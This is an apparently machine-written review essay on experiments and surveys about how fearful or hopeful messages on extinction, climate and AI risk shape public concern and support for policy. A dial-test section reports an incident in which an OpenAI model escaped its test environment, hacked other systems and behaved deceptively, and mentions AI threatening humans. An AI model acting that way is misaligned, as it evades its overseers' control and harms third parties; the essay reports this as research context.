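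There is newer evidence on whether such judgements affect what people want governments to do. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

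People did think extinction was possible. The median American estimate was a 5 per cent chance within a hundred years, and the median Chinese estimate was 15 per cent for this century. But the median American said the chance would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing extinction should become the top priority.

Coleman and colleagues tried to lower that threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half of them first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This comparison made the much larger stakes of extinction more obvious, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. Yet when people then chose between spending on preventing extinction and spending on ordinary issues, the two groups' answers barely differed, averaging 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the other on a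 scale from −3 to +3 (*d* = 0.07).

In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. This also failed to change their priorities, and it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12 per cent to 5 per cent. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win people over by teaching them the arithmetic of existential risk.

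Neither experiment described a wonderful future, so Ord's vision might still succeed where the city and the arithmetic failed. But the results make it risky to assume that people who come to see extinction as uniquely bad will want to spend more on preventing it.

The survey also supports the suspicion that self-efficacy is the weak point of messages about extinction. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans rated governments' ability to reduce the risk at 5.8 on average, and typical citizens' ability at only 3.0.

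### Climate doomism

Climate doomism is the belief that nothing people do can now prevent catastrophic warming. The climate scientist Michael Mann has argued that it may be a greater threat to climate action than denial, because someone who thinks the cause is lost has as little reason to act as someone who thinks there is no problem. A pessimist who thinks action could still help is not a doomist in this sense.

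Some people blame frightening messages for doomism, while others think the public isn't frightened enough, and Troy notes in *Can you picture it* (2025) that the argument continues. The metaphor of a cliff edge may contribute to doomism, because it suggests that the world is safe until disaster comes all at once. Many climate scientists dislike this metaphor because warming does more damage with every fraction of a degree. Mann prefers a minefield, where each further step adds to the danger and it is always worth stopping.

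*Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,542 Americans who believed in climate change. Each read a short article that described climate change as a cliff edge, a minefield or, in the control group, simply an issue. Half of the articles with a metaphor presented people as actors, with sentences such as "we are driving the earth towards a climate change cliff edge" and "we are working to avoid disaster". The other half left the human actors out. The researchers excluded participants who failed a question about what they had read, which left 1,201.

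Participants then answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 6:

- how urgent it is for the United States to reduce its energy use;
- how likely the country is to avoid the worst-case scenario, which the researchers called feasibility;
- how far the participant's own actions can help, which they called agency.

The researchers treated scores of 1 to 3 as low and 4 to 6 as high. They counted someone as a doomist if she gave a high score for urgency and a low score for feasibility, agency or both.

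This test is much looser than the definition of doomism suggests. Across the whole sample, 58 per cent gave a low score for feasibility and only 4 per cent gave a low score for urgency, so at least 54 per cent must have counted as doomists. Someone who thinks the country will probably cope, but that her own recycling makes little difference, would also count as a doomist. The researchers concede that the agency question may just measure people's accurate sense of how little one person can do.

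In the statistical model, the probability of a low feasibility score was 66 per cent in the control group, 59 per cent with the cliff edge and 58 per cent with the minefield. The improvement was significant for the minefield but not for the cliff edge, and the two metaphors did not differ significantly from each other. Articles with human actors lowered the probability to 56 per cent, also a significant improvement. None of the articles significantly changed how urgent people thought the problem was or how much they thought their own actions could help.

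When the researchers looked at each article separately, the cliff and minefield metaphors both made people significantly more confident than the control article did, but only when human actors were present. They concluded that a metaphor may need human agency to work. Their design doesn't establish this, because no article had human actors throughout and no metaphor. The word "we" might account for the whole effect.

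### A book named after a cliff edge

These results should somewhat reassure Ord, because they give no sign that a cliff edge makes people more hopeless. The main objection to the image in climate communication is that warming is gradual. That objection hardly applies to his subject, because humanity either goes extinct or doesn't. A minefield is also an attractive image for existential risk, because it conveys how a modest danger in each century adds up over time.

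The cliff-edge metaphor also implies that the ground at the top is worth staying on. *Navigating the climate change minefield* cites the Indigenous scholar Kyle Whyte, who objects that some peoples already live in a dystopia. Ord partly avoids this problem because his travellers are on a narrow ledge and have somewhere better to go.

If the wording about human actors is what helped, Ord's text should do better than his title. He says repeatedly in the book that people created most of the danger and can reduce it, whereas the title "The Precipice" doesn't mention people. A publicist could mention them by writing that we are on a dangerous ledge and can reach firm ground. But the Americans in the experiment already believed in the danger and had just read about wind power, solar power and more efficient cars. A reader new to existential risk would need to be told what people can do to reduce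 it.

### The last six seconds of a video

Perhaps the most obvious advice for writing about a frightening subject is to end on a hopeful note. Three American experiments published in 2020 tested this by giving all participants the same appeal about climate change and varying only the ending.

In one experiment, 200 people read an illustrated article with either a pessimistic or an optimistic ending. Those who read the pessimistic ending rated the risk of global warming at 5.66 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.20 for the optimistic ending (*d* of about 0.24), a difference that just missed statistical significance. In the next experiment, 449 people watched the video that the article drew on, with the final six seconds edited to be pessimistic or optimistic, and then read a matching ending. The ratings were 5.56 for the pessimistic version and 5.17 for the optimistic one, a statistically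 significant difference. People also found the pessimistic endings more emotionally intense.

The pessimistic ending still allowed that people could turn things around. For the last experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,115, the researchers added a fatalistic ending that said it was too late. They asked participants whether their own actions influenced climate change. The answers did not differ significantly between the optimistic, pessimistic and fatalistic endings.

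The researchers nonetheless concluded that pessimistic endings can strengthen people's belief that their behaviour matters. They reasoned that these endings aroused more emotion, and that people who felt more emotion believed more strongly in their own influence. But the link between emotion and this belief is only a correlation. Someone who already cares about the climate may be both more moved by a video and more convinced that her choices count. If pessimistic endings did strengthen the belief through emotion, something else must have weakened it by about as much, because the belief did not differ overall between endings.

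The test of fatalism wasn't very severe either. Participants rated how positive the ending was, and the fatalistic version averaged 2.98, not far below the pessimistic version's 3.36. Readers may not have fully taken in that it was too late, or may not have believed it.

These experiments also lacked a control group that saw no appeal, so they can't show whether the gloomy endings raised concern or the hopeful ones lowered it. A communicator might accept a hopeful ending that raises concern less than a gloomy one if it also increases support for a remedy, but she would be less willing to use one that leaves readers less concerned than before.

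### Good news about emissions

Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, looked for this sort of complacency. They could draw on real good news, because in 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions.

Readers of the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than readers of the pessimistic one. They were also less motivated to reduce climate change, as critics of optimistic messages had feared. Supporters had expected such messages to make people feel more capable of making a difference, but these readers felt no more capable than the others. This comparison alone doesn't show that the optimistic message left people less motivated than no message would have, but it does count against using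 such messages to inspire action.

In a separate survey of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that motivation correlated strongly with negative emotions about climate change and much more weakly with hope. Worry might motivate people, or people who are already active might worry more.

This is a problem for the view that hope is simply a better motivator than fear. But Hornsey and Fielding told their readers that a dangerous trend had slowed, not that a particular law or technology could slow it further, so a reader could reasonably conclude that other people had the problem under control.

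### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on climate messages, which analysed answers from 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*, and they measured more than one response.

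They then measured four outcomes. People rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, both on scales from 0 to 100. They said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. Finally, they could generate a donation to plant real trees by working through up to eight tedious pages of numbers and picking out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, so contributing took a little time and effort.

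In one intervention, people received "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. In another, they described what they were doing about the climate in a letter to a child they knew, to be read when the child was an adult in about 2055. The results varied widely by outcome.

| Outcome | Doom and gloom | Letter to the future |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No detectable fall on average | No detectable fall on average |
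| Support for climate policies | No detectable fall on average, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief in climate change | Up 2.6%, the largest rise of the 11 |
| Willingness to share the fact | Up 12.1%, the largest rise of the 11 | Up |
| Trees planted | Fewer | Fewer |

A newspaper editor who wants readers to share an article would choose the doom-and-gloom message. A campaigner seeking support for a law would choose the letter-writing task, especially because it worked across almost the whole range from sceptics to firm believers. No intervention got more trees planted than the control text, a passage from Dickens.

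Both interventions took a long time, and people may have been too tired or busy to look at numbers afterwards. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each intervention took, some of the negative effects on tree planting remained, while five of the shorter interventions appeared to increase tree planting. Doom and gloom and the letter were not among the five. Alternatively, thinking about an enormous problem may have made planting a tree seem futile. There was also limited room for improvement, as 53 per cent of the control group completed all eight pages.

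Either way, these results suggest that measuring only clicks or opinions can mislead. In a related study, academics could not reliably predict how the interventions would affect tree planting by Americans.

The letter is closer to Ord's argument that people living now owe something to those who come after them than to an ordinary hope appeal, since nobody promised the child a good world. Ord usually makes this argument about generations too distant to imagine, whereas the letter is addressed to one particular child, and the writer has to account for her own conduct. Writing it also takes effort that is hard to get from readers of a leaflet or a book. We don't know how much of the 2.6 per cent came from the idea of a future generation and how much from spending several minutes writing to a loved child.

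### Two kinds of hope

Researchers have used the word "hope" both for messages that the danger is shrinking thanks to progress already made and for messages that it would shrink if people took a particular action.

Suppose a town is at risk of flooding. In terms of the extended parallel process model, the good news that the river has dropped half a metre since Monday mainly lowers the threat, which gives residents a reason to go home. Telling them that the town will stay dry if they raise the bank by half a metre leaves the threat in place but raises response efficacy, so they have a reason to help.

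Hornsey and Fielding tested hope about progress already made, whereas Vlasceanu and colleagues included something much closer to hope about action, so their results don't really conflict. In the second study's intervention on collective action, people learned that there was still time to limit climate change and read about problems that others had solved by working together, such as the damage to the ozone layer. This increased support for climate policies among people who already had a modest to high belief in climate change.

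The ozone example also describes past progress, but on a different problem and as the result of something people did. A reader can take it as proof that cooperation works without concluding that the climate is safe. Whether good news leaves people with work to do seems to matter more than whether it describes the past.

A survey described in Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) drew a similar distinction among people's existing beliefs. People with constructive hope agreed that "humanity will rise to the occasion", while those with false hope thought nature would take care of the problem. People with constructive doubt thought most people were unwilling to act, while those with fatalistic doubt thought humans could not affect the climate at all. Constructive hope and constructive doubt were both associated with more support for climate policies and more willingness to take political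 action, while false hope and fatalistic doubt were associated with less of each. These are again correlations, but they suggest that pessimists who think action matters may be more likely to support it than optimists who think it is unnecessary.

The distinction between the two kinds of hope explains only part of the disagreement between the experiments. They also measured different outcomes. Schubert and colleagues measured a moral judgement about extinction, while the experiments on endings measured perceived risk and personal influence. This difference matters because Vlasceanu and colleagues found that a single message could raise one outcome and lower another. Some researchers also compared a hopeful message with a gloomy one, while others compared it with an unrelated text, such as a passage from Dickens. A hopeful message that does worse than a frightening one may still do better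 than an unrelated text.

A fair comparison between hope and fear would also give both groups equal reason to think that action matters. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, included such a comparison in an experiment with 7,624 Americans and 17 interventions. Some participants imagined a good future resulting from climate action, and others imagined a bad future resulting from inaction. Because action decides the outcome in both stories, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the future that people picture. Some of the 17 interventions increased people's intentions to share information and to act, without backfiring on other outcomes. The trade-off that Vlasceanu and colleagues found may therefore be avoidable, although stating an intention to fly less or to volunteer takes less effort than working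 through eight pages of numbers.

Ord offers both kinds of hope but mostly keeps them separate. He presents falling poverty and rising literacy as progress already made, but he doesn't claim similar progress on existential risk, which he thinks has grown. The poverty figures can therefore serve, as the ozone layer did, as evidence of what people can achieve together.

Ord puts the chance of catastrophe at one in six with a serious effort to avoid it, and reportedly at one in three without one. This comparison expresses hope about action better than any of his images. A reader can see from it that the danger is very large and that, in Ord's judgement, people can halve it.

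## Experiments on hopeful and fearful AI messages

AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate of existential risk this century, but for some time there was little evidence on how to talk about that risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of such risks, measured awareness of the danger from AI at 7 per cent early in 2023 and 12 per cent around the middle of the year. ChatGPT had come out the previous November and AI was constantly in the news, so the rise doesn't show which messages worked. Researchers have since compared messages directly, though few of them use "hope" in Ord's sense.

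### One danger, three articles

Johanna Roniger ran the experiment that comes closest to directly comparing fearful and hopeful messages. It was for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, which she wrote over one summer. She took several questions from 2023 opinion polls by the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. Each article explained that AI was advancing quickly and might cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fear article covered only the dangers. The hope article was more optimistic and described promising work on reducing the dangers. The mixed article moved from fear to hope, so it is the closest of the three to *The Precipice*.

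The hope article offered hope that people could deal with the problem, so it mainly conveyed what fear-appeal research calls response efficacy. None of the articles described humanity flourishing for a billion years.

Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised these ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the control group, 2 per cent chose 7, compared with 9 per cent of those who read the fear article, or about 6 people compared with 27 if the four groups were equal in size. The fear article also cut the share who chose 1 to a third of that in the control group, so it reached some people who would otherwise have dismissed the danger.

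Roniger found that the alarming article raised risk perception mainly by making readers fearful, but readers also found it less credible, which weakened the effect. It might have raised risk perception more if readers had believed it more. This fits the reaction of Boudry, the philosopher who said he would probably have dismissed talk of extinction from anyone but Ord. Readers tend to suspect that a stranger who writes an alarming article is exaggerating.

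### A regulator or a pause

The results were different when Roniger asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Average support was highest among those who read the hope article, but the three articles did not differ significantly.

With about 300 people in each group, an experiment would miss a true difference of *d* = 0.1 about three times in four, so hope may have a small advantage that Roniger could not detect, or it may have none. A campaigner could reasonably conclude that the hopeful article did no worse than the frightening one, which is useful if she has other reasons to prefer it.

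People who felt more afraid were more likely to support the regulator, even though the fear article didn't produce the most support. This is possible because an article can affect more than fear. The fear article might make a reader more afraid, and so more likely to want a regulator, but also more doubtful that any regulator could cope. The hope article might leave a reader less afraid but more confident that regulation would work. Roniger attributes the hope article's higher average support at least partly to this confidence and to the article's greater credibility. She thinks perceived effectiveness may affect support even more than fear does.

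She also asked about a six-month pause on some AI development, after summarising different sides' views of the idea. The fear article had the strongest effect here. People who felt more fearful tended to support a pause more, and those who felt more hopeful tended to support it less. Women and older people were also more likely to support one.

The difference between the two policies makes sense, because a regulator appeals to people who think the danger is manageable, while a pause appeals more to people who doubt that those in charge are managing it. News of promising safety work is a reason to fund more of it, but it can also be a reason not to pause AI development. The same hopeful article could therefore help a campaign for a regulator and weaken a campaign for a pause, so whether hope works depends on what the campaigner wants people to support.

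Finally, Roniger asked whether people intended to read more about AI risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. People who felt more fear or more hope tended to have stronger intentions. The fear and hope articles both strengthened these intentions slightly compared with the control group. She reports no such increase for the mixed article, which did not rank first on any of her main outcomes. This is mildly discouraging for Ord's mixture of fear and hope, but a short article is a poor stand-in for a book with hundreds of pages to evoke both.

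Roniger assigned articles at random but could not assign feelings, so her findings about what fearful and hopeful readers wanted are only correlations, as in the experiments on climate endings. The feelings people already have may also change what they take from a message. In *How the Public Makes Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,206 American adults and found that people who had seen more about AI in the media supported it more strongly, especially if they felt more anger and less hope about it, though this is also a correlation.

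Roniger acknowledges other weaknesses in the dissertation. She wrote only one article for each approach, so readers may have responded to something other than its emotional tone. She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the statistical analysis, and she urges caution in interpreting the results. She had not published the dissertation when she described it on the Effective Altruism Forum. The finding that fear raises risk perception is probably right, since it agrees with decades of work on health. Her explanations of why hope helped with regulation need to be tested in another experiment.

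### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some researchers who work on AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, deepfake pornography and misinformation, argue that frightening stories about extinction draw attention away from these harms, and that this suits technology companies. If they are right, a message about existential risk could have its intended effect and still do damage.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. Most of the participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Each group saw five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New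 York Times to keep the style the same across groups.

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people think AI less capable of causing immediate harm; that rating rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People who learn that AI might escape human control may well find it easier to believe that AI can spread lies.

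There was one contrary result in the second experiment, where people who had seen the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would have less impact if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and even if none were true, three or four would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance. After they adjusted for this, the fall just missed significance (*P* = 0.051).

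The third experiment was larger, and each participant rated every kind of harm instead of one chosen at random. The extinction headlines raised the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.11 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported *P* value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely. On balance, the evidence is against the idea that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, though it is a little weaker than the paper's title suggests.

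*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, puts it even more strongly, saying that Hoes checked the claim about distraction and it "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

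The experiments also can't show whether governments or funders neglect present harms because extinction gets so much attention, which is a large part of what the critics fear. They tested five headlines in an online survey, and a person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a parliament can debate two bills or a newspaper can lead with two stories. The results do suggest that ordinary readers don't stop caring about present harms when they hear about larger ones.

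In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential catastrophe means human extinction, but resembles Schubert's finding that most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad. When people name their own fears, they also tend to choose more immediate ones. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears from 330 members of the American public. Fewer jobs came up 144 times and uncontrollable AI 49 times.

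### When extinction has to compete with jobs

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The study used maximum difference scaling. Each participant saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make her act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting her representative. She did this 15 times, so she saw each message about three times on average. Making participants choose avoids a common problem with ratings, where polite participants can give every message a high score.

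Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did very well, with little difference between the strongest and weakest of these. Existential risk came last, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, but even they ranked it only fourth out of six.

These scores are relative. Suppose each of six leaflets would raise support for AI regulation by between 5 and 10 points. Maximum difference scaling would still rank one of them last, and its score might be negative because people often chose it as the weakest of four. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people preferred other messages to the ones about existential risk. Without a control group, they couldn't show that the existential risk messages had no effect, though the paper implies this by saying that those messages "fail to mobilize concern or action".

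People's preferences are also a questionable guide to what they would do, and the test did not measure actions such as signing a petition. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can do best in the survey because it describes a worry people already have, without giving them any new reason to write to a politician.

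The paper explains the weakness of extinction messages with three ideas from psychology. People become defensive when something reminds them of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI seems unrealistic to them, and they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues admit having no direct experimental evidence that any of this happens with AI. Participants in the experiments by Roniger and by Hoes and Gilardi became more concerned after reading about extinction, which counts against the strongest version of the first idea.

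The third idea is more promising. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, better than those about existential risk, and appealed particularly to the oldest participants and to Donald Trump voters. These weapons are neither a small nor an everyday danger, so the existential-risk messages may have done worse because people couldn't picture how the catastrophe would happen. If so, Ord's engineered pandemic should be easier to campaign on than a machine that takes control of the future. However, recent news about global security may also have helped the messages about weapons.

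The gap looks smaller in other polls. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60 per cent of people in several polls were concerned about losing control of AI. The questions differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But many people seem to worry about losing control of AI when a pollster raises it, and to rank it low when they have to choose among concerns.

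### What the researchers wanted to find

Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the answer, though it isn't obvious which answer they would prefer. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and another works for Blue State, a campaigning agency. They say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they may have wanted the existential-risk messages to work best. But they also argue for mobilising people around everyday harms, and the test supports that strategy.

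They hope that public anger about AI's effects on jobs or children will lead to rules that also guard against catastrophe. A government that responds to suicides linked to chatbots might require companies to test their systems before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for harm. The same requirements could later help catch a system capable of designing a weapon. The paper compares this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. It also acknowledges that the plan could stall, for example if politicians put an age limit on chatbots and do nothing more.

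This could also damage trust. A parent who joins a campaign to protect children and later learns that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction may feel misled. Organisers can avoid this by saying from the start that they care about both, and Hoes and Gilardi's findings give them little reason to fear that mentioning extinction will make people care less about the children.

### A real incident in the middle of the script

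Engagious (2026), in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, describes an attempt to fit the everyday and the catastrophic into one message. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. Engagious ran two rounds, in late July and in August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It recommends that a message take its topics in this order:

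1. present problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy;
2. a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively;
3. future dangers, including people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI that threatens humans by itself;
4. specific government measures, such as federal tests, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

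In the first round, Engagious's script asked people to take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Details then emerged of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack and reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

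This roughly fits the availability heuristic. A listener who has heard of one machine breaking out of a test can use that example to imagine something worse. People in the second round mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps partly because the new script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that also suggests vividness is valuable. People read stories about AI that harmed either one identifiable victim or a group. They found the stories about groups more vivid. Once the researchers adjusted for vividness and readers' sense of control, the type of victim had no detectable effect on readers' concern. The single suffering child that charities often prefer to show may not suit messages about a danger that affects everyone.

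The dial tests are weaker evidence than an experiment. Engagious doesn't state how many people took part or who paid for the research, though it calls one script "pro-safety" and the other "opposition", which suggests a client who favours regulation. Between the rounds, it added the incident and the references to science fiction. It also replaced the argument that AI makes people stupider, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanising. The attack probably helped, because participants talked about it, but with several changes made at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement it caused. Engagious also didn't report testing the four topics in a different order.

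People in the first round supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which may be the most surprising result. On that evidence, a campaigner who only wants people to approve of testing and incident reports may not need to persuade them that extinction is a real risk. She may still need to if she wants them to put AI ahead of healthcare when they vote.

Doubts about the remedy came up here too. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about the dangers, but they much preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. These people were frightened enough and wanted to know whether the plan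 would work.

### Who believes in the wonderful future?

Engagious also tried a "techno-optimistic" script that argued the other side. Participants did not believe its claims about rapid gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested statements about AI on American voters and concluded that expansive praise has limited appeal, whereas calls for careful stewardship get much more agreement. The most popular positive statement came from Altman, who said that AI would speed up scientific progress and that "the future can be vastly better than the present", a hope Ord shares. Only 38 per cent of voters agreed with the statement, though just 18 per cent disagreed and the other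 44 per cent did neither.

These results don't settle whether Ord's approach works. Altman's statement credits AI with the good future, so a voter who dislikes AI companies might reject it and still believe that humanity has a great deal to look forward to. The script in the dial tests presented AI's benefits as a reason to worry less about regulation, whereas Ord presents a good future as a reason to worry more about losing it. The results do point to one problem for him. People have heard extravagant promises from businesses with something to sell, so a hopeful message about AI will sound more like an advertisement than one about asteroids would.

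People's hopes for AI tend to be fairly practical. The 330 Americans in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* most often mentioned better social services such as medicine (74 times), followed by help with repetitive tasks (65) and easier access to information (50). A writer who wants to describe a future worth protecting might start with curing a disease before turning to humanity's future in space.

The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* raises a different problem with grand visions. Researchers at the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people understand public issues, find that the public tends to think of AI as either utopian progress or an unavoidable apocalypse. Both views make the outcome seem inevitable and regulation pointless. The institute advises reminding people that humans design, make and operate AI products. Ord largely follows that advice when he writes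 that humanity's future depends on its choices, and the climate articles that used the word "we" are consistent with it. But the advice comes from research on how people think, and it would take an experiment to show that following it changes anyone's mind.

### An evening at Harvard

Most of these studies used a few sentences or a short article. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the effect of about an hour of argument. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, had collected objections beforehand and used them to question Soares for 35 minutes. The audience then asked questions for another 13.

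About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer rose from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent.

That makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. When the answers come in wide ranges, the median can move by 20 points if a few people near the middle of the group switch to the next range.

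The effect depended on how much people already knew.

| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers naturally moved most, because they heard the most that was new to them. The experts' fall may mean nothing, since it comes from two people.

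The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and was already worried about AI. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent in a national poll in 2023 and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates. The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study, which discusses most of these limits.

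The survey asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so the answers are more comparable to Ord's reported estimate of one in three, which assumes no serious effort, than to his one in six, which assumes one. Someone could leave the talk convinced that unrestrained AI would probably be fatal but hopeful that governments would restrain it. Kestin and Soares did not ask about that hope, so their results can't show whether the talk made people more determined or more resigned.

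In an earlier pilot study, Noah Wilson tested something much shorter, an article explaining superintelligence that people read for about three minutes. Afterwards, 52 per cent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 per cent said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People are not very good at judging how much an article has changed their minds, and they can usually guess which answer the researcher wants. The pilot and the Harvard survey both suggest that a direct explanation of the danger can raise concern, but neither compared it with a hopeful alternative.

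### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested Ord's three-phase story, about AI or anything else. Schubert and colleagues tested a description of a splendid future, and Roniger tested a hopeful account of the remedy, but nobody seems to have combined the two with existential security and the long reflection and compared the result with a plainer message.

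It would not be hard to test what Ord's story adds once people already have a remedy. Researchers could give one group an article about the danger from AI and the measures that would reduce it, and another group the same article with Ord's three phases added. The difference between the groups might well be small, and to have a four in five chance of detecting a *d* of 0.1, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group, about five times as many as Roniger had. They could also measure at least one behavior by giving everyone a few dollars and the chance to donate some of it.

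| Study | Design | Outcome | Which message did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | 1,200 Americans, assigned at random to a fear, hope or mixed article or a control group | Risk perception | Fear |
| | | Support for a federal regulator | Hope had the highest average, but the three articles did not differ significantly |
| | | Support for a six-month pause | Fear |
| | | Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Fear and hope both slightly above the control group |
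| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons in three experiments, assigned at random to headlines or a control group | Concern about existential and immediate risks | Extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe, with no consistent loss of concern about present harms |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans chose the strongest and weakest of four messages, 15 times each; no control group | Which message people thought most likely to make them act | Jobs, with children also strong; existential risk came last |
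| Engagious | Two rounds of focus groups with dials; number of people not stated | Reactions to scripts | Present harms, then a real incident, future dangers and specific measures; the techno-optimistic script did poorly |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people surveyed before and after a talk; no control group | Estimated probability of catastrophe | Only one message; the mean rose by about six points |
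| Wilson | Pilot study of one short article | Self-reported change in concern and in support for regulation | Only one message; just over half reported a moderate or large increase in each |

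## Messages that say doom is the default

Nate Soares's talk at Harvard was part of a campaign whose message differs from Ord's view that humanity will more likely than not survive the century with its future intact. A doom-centred message presents catastrophe as the likely or default outcome, avoidable only through drastic action. The best-known examples come from Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Between 2022 and 2025, they shifted from saying that survival was out of reach to explaining how people could survive.

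### Dying with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve, or even try very hard to solve, alignment, the problem of making an advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He argued that since survival was unattainable, people should try to make the end less shameful. In his view, a species that had heard a clear warning would die with a little more dignity than one that walked "completely oblivious into the whirling propeller blades".

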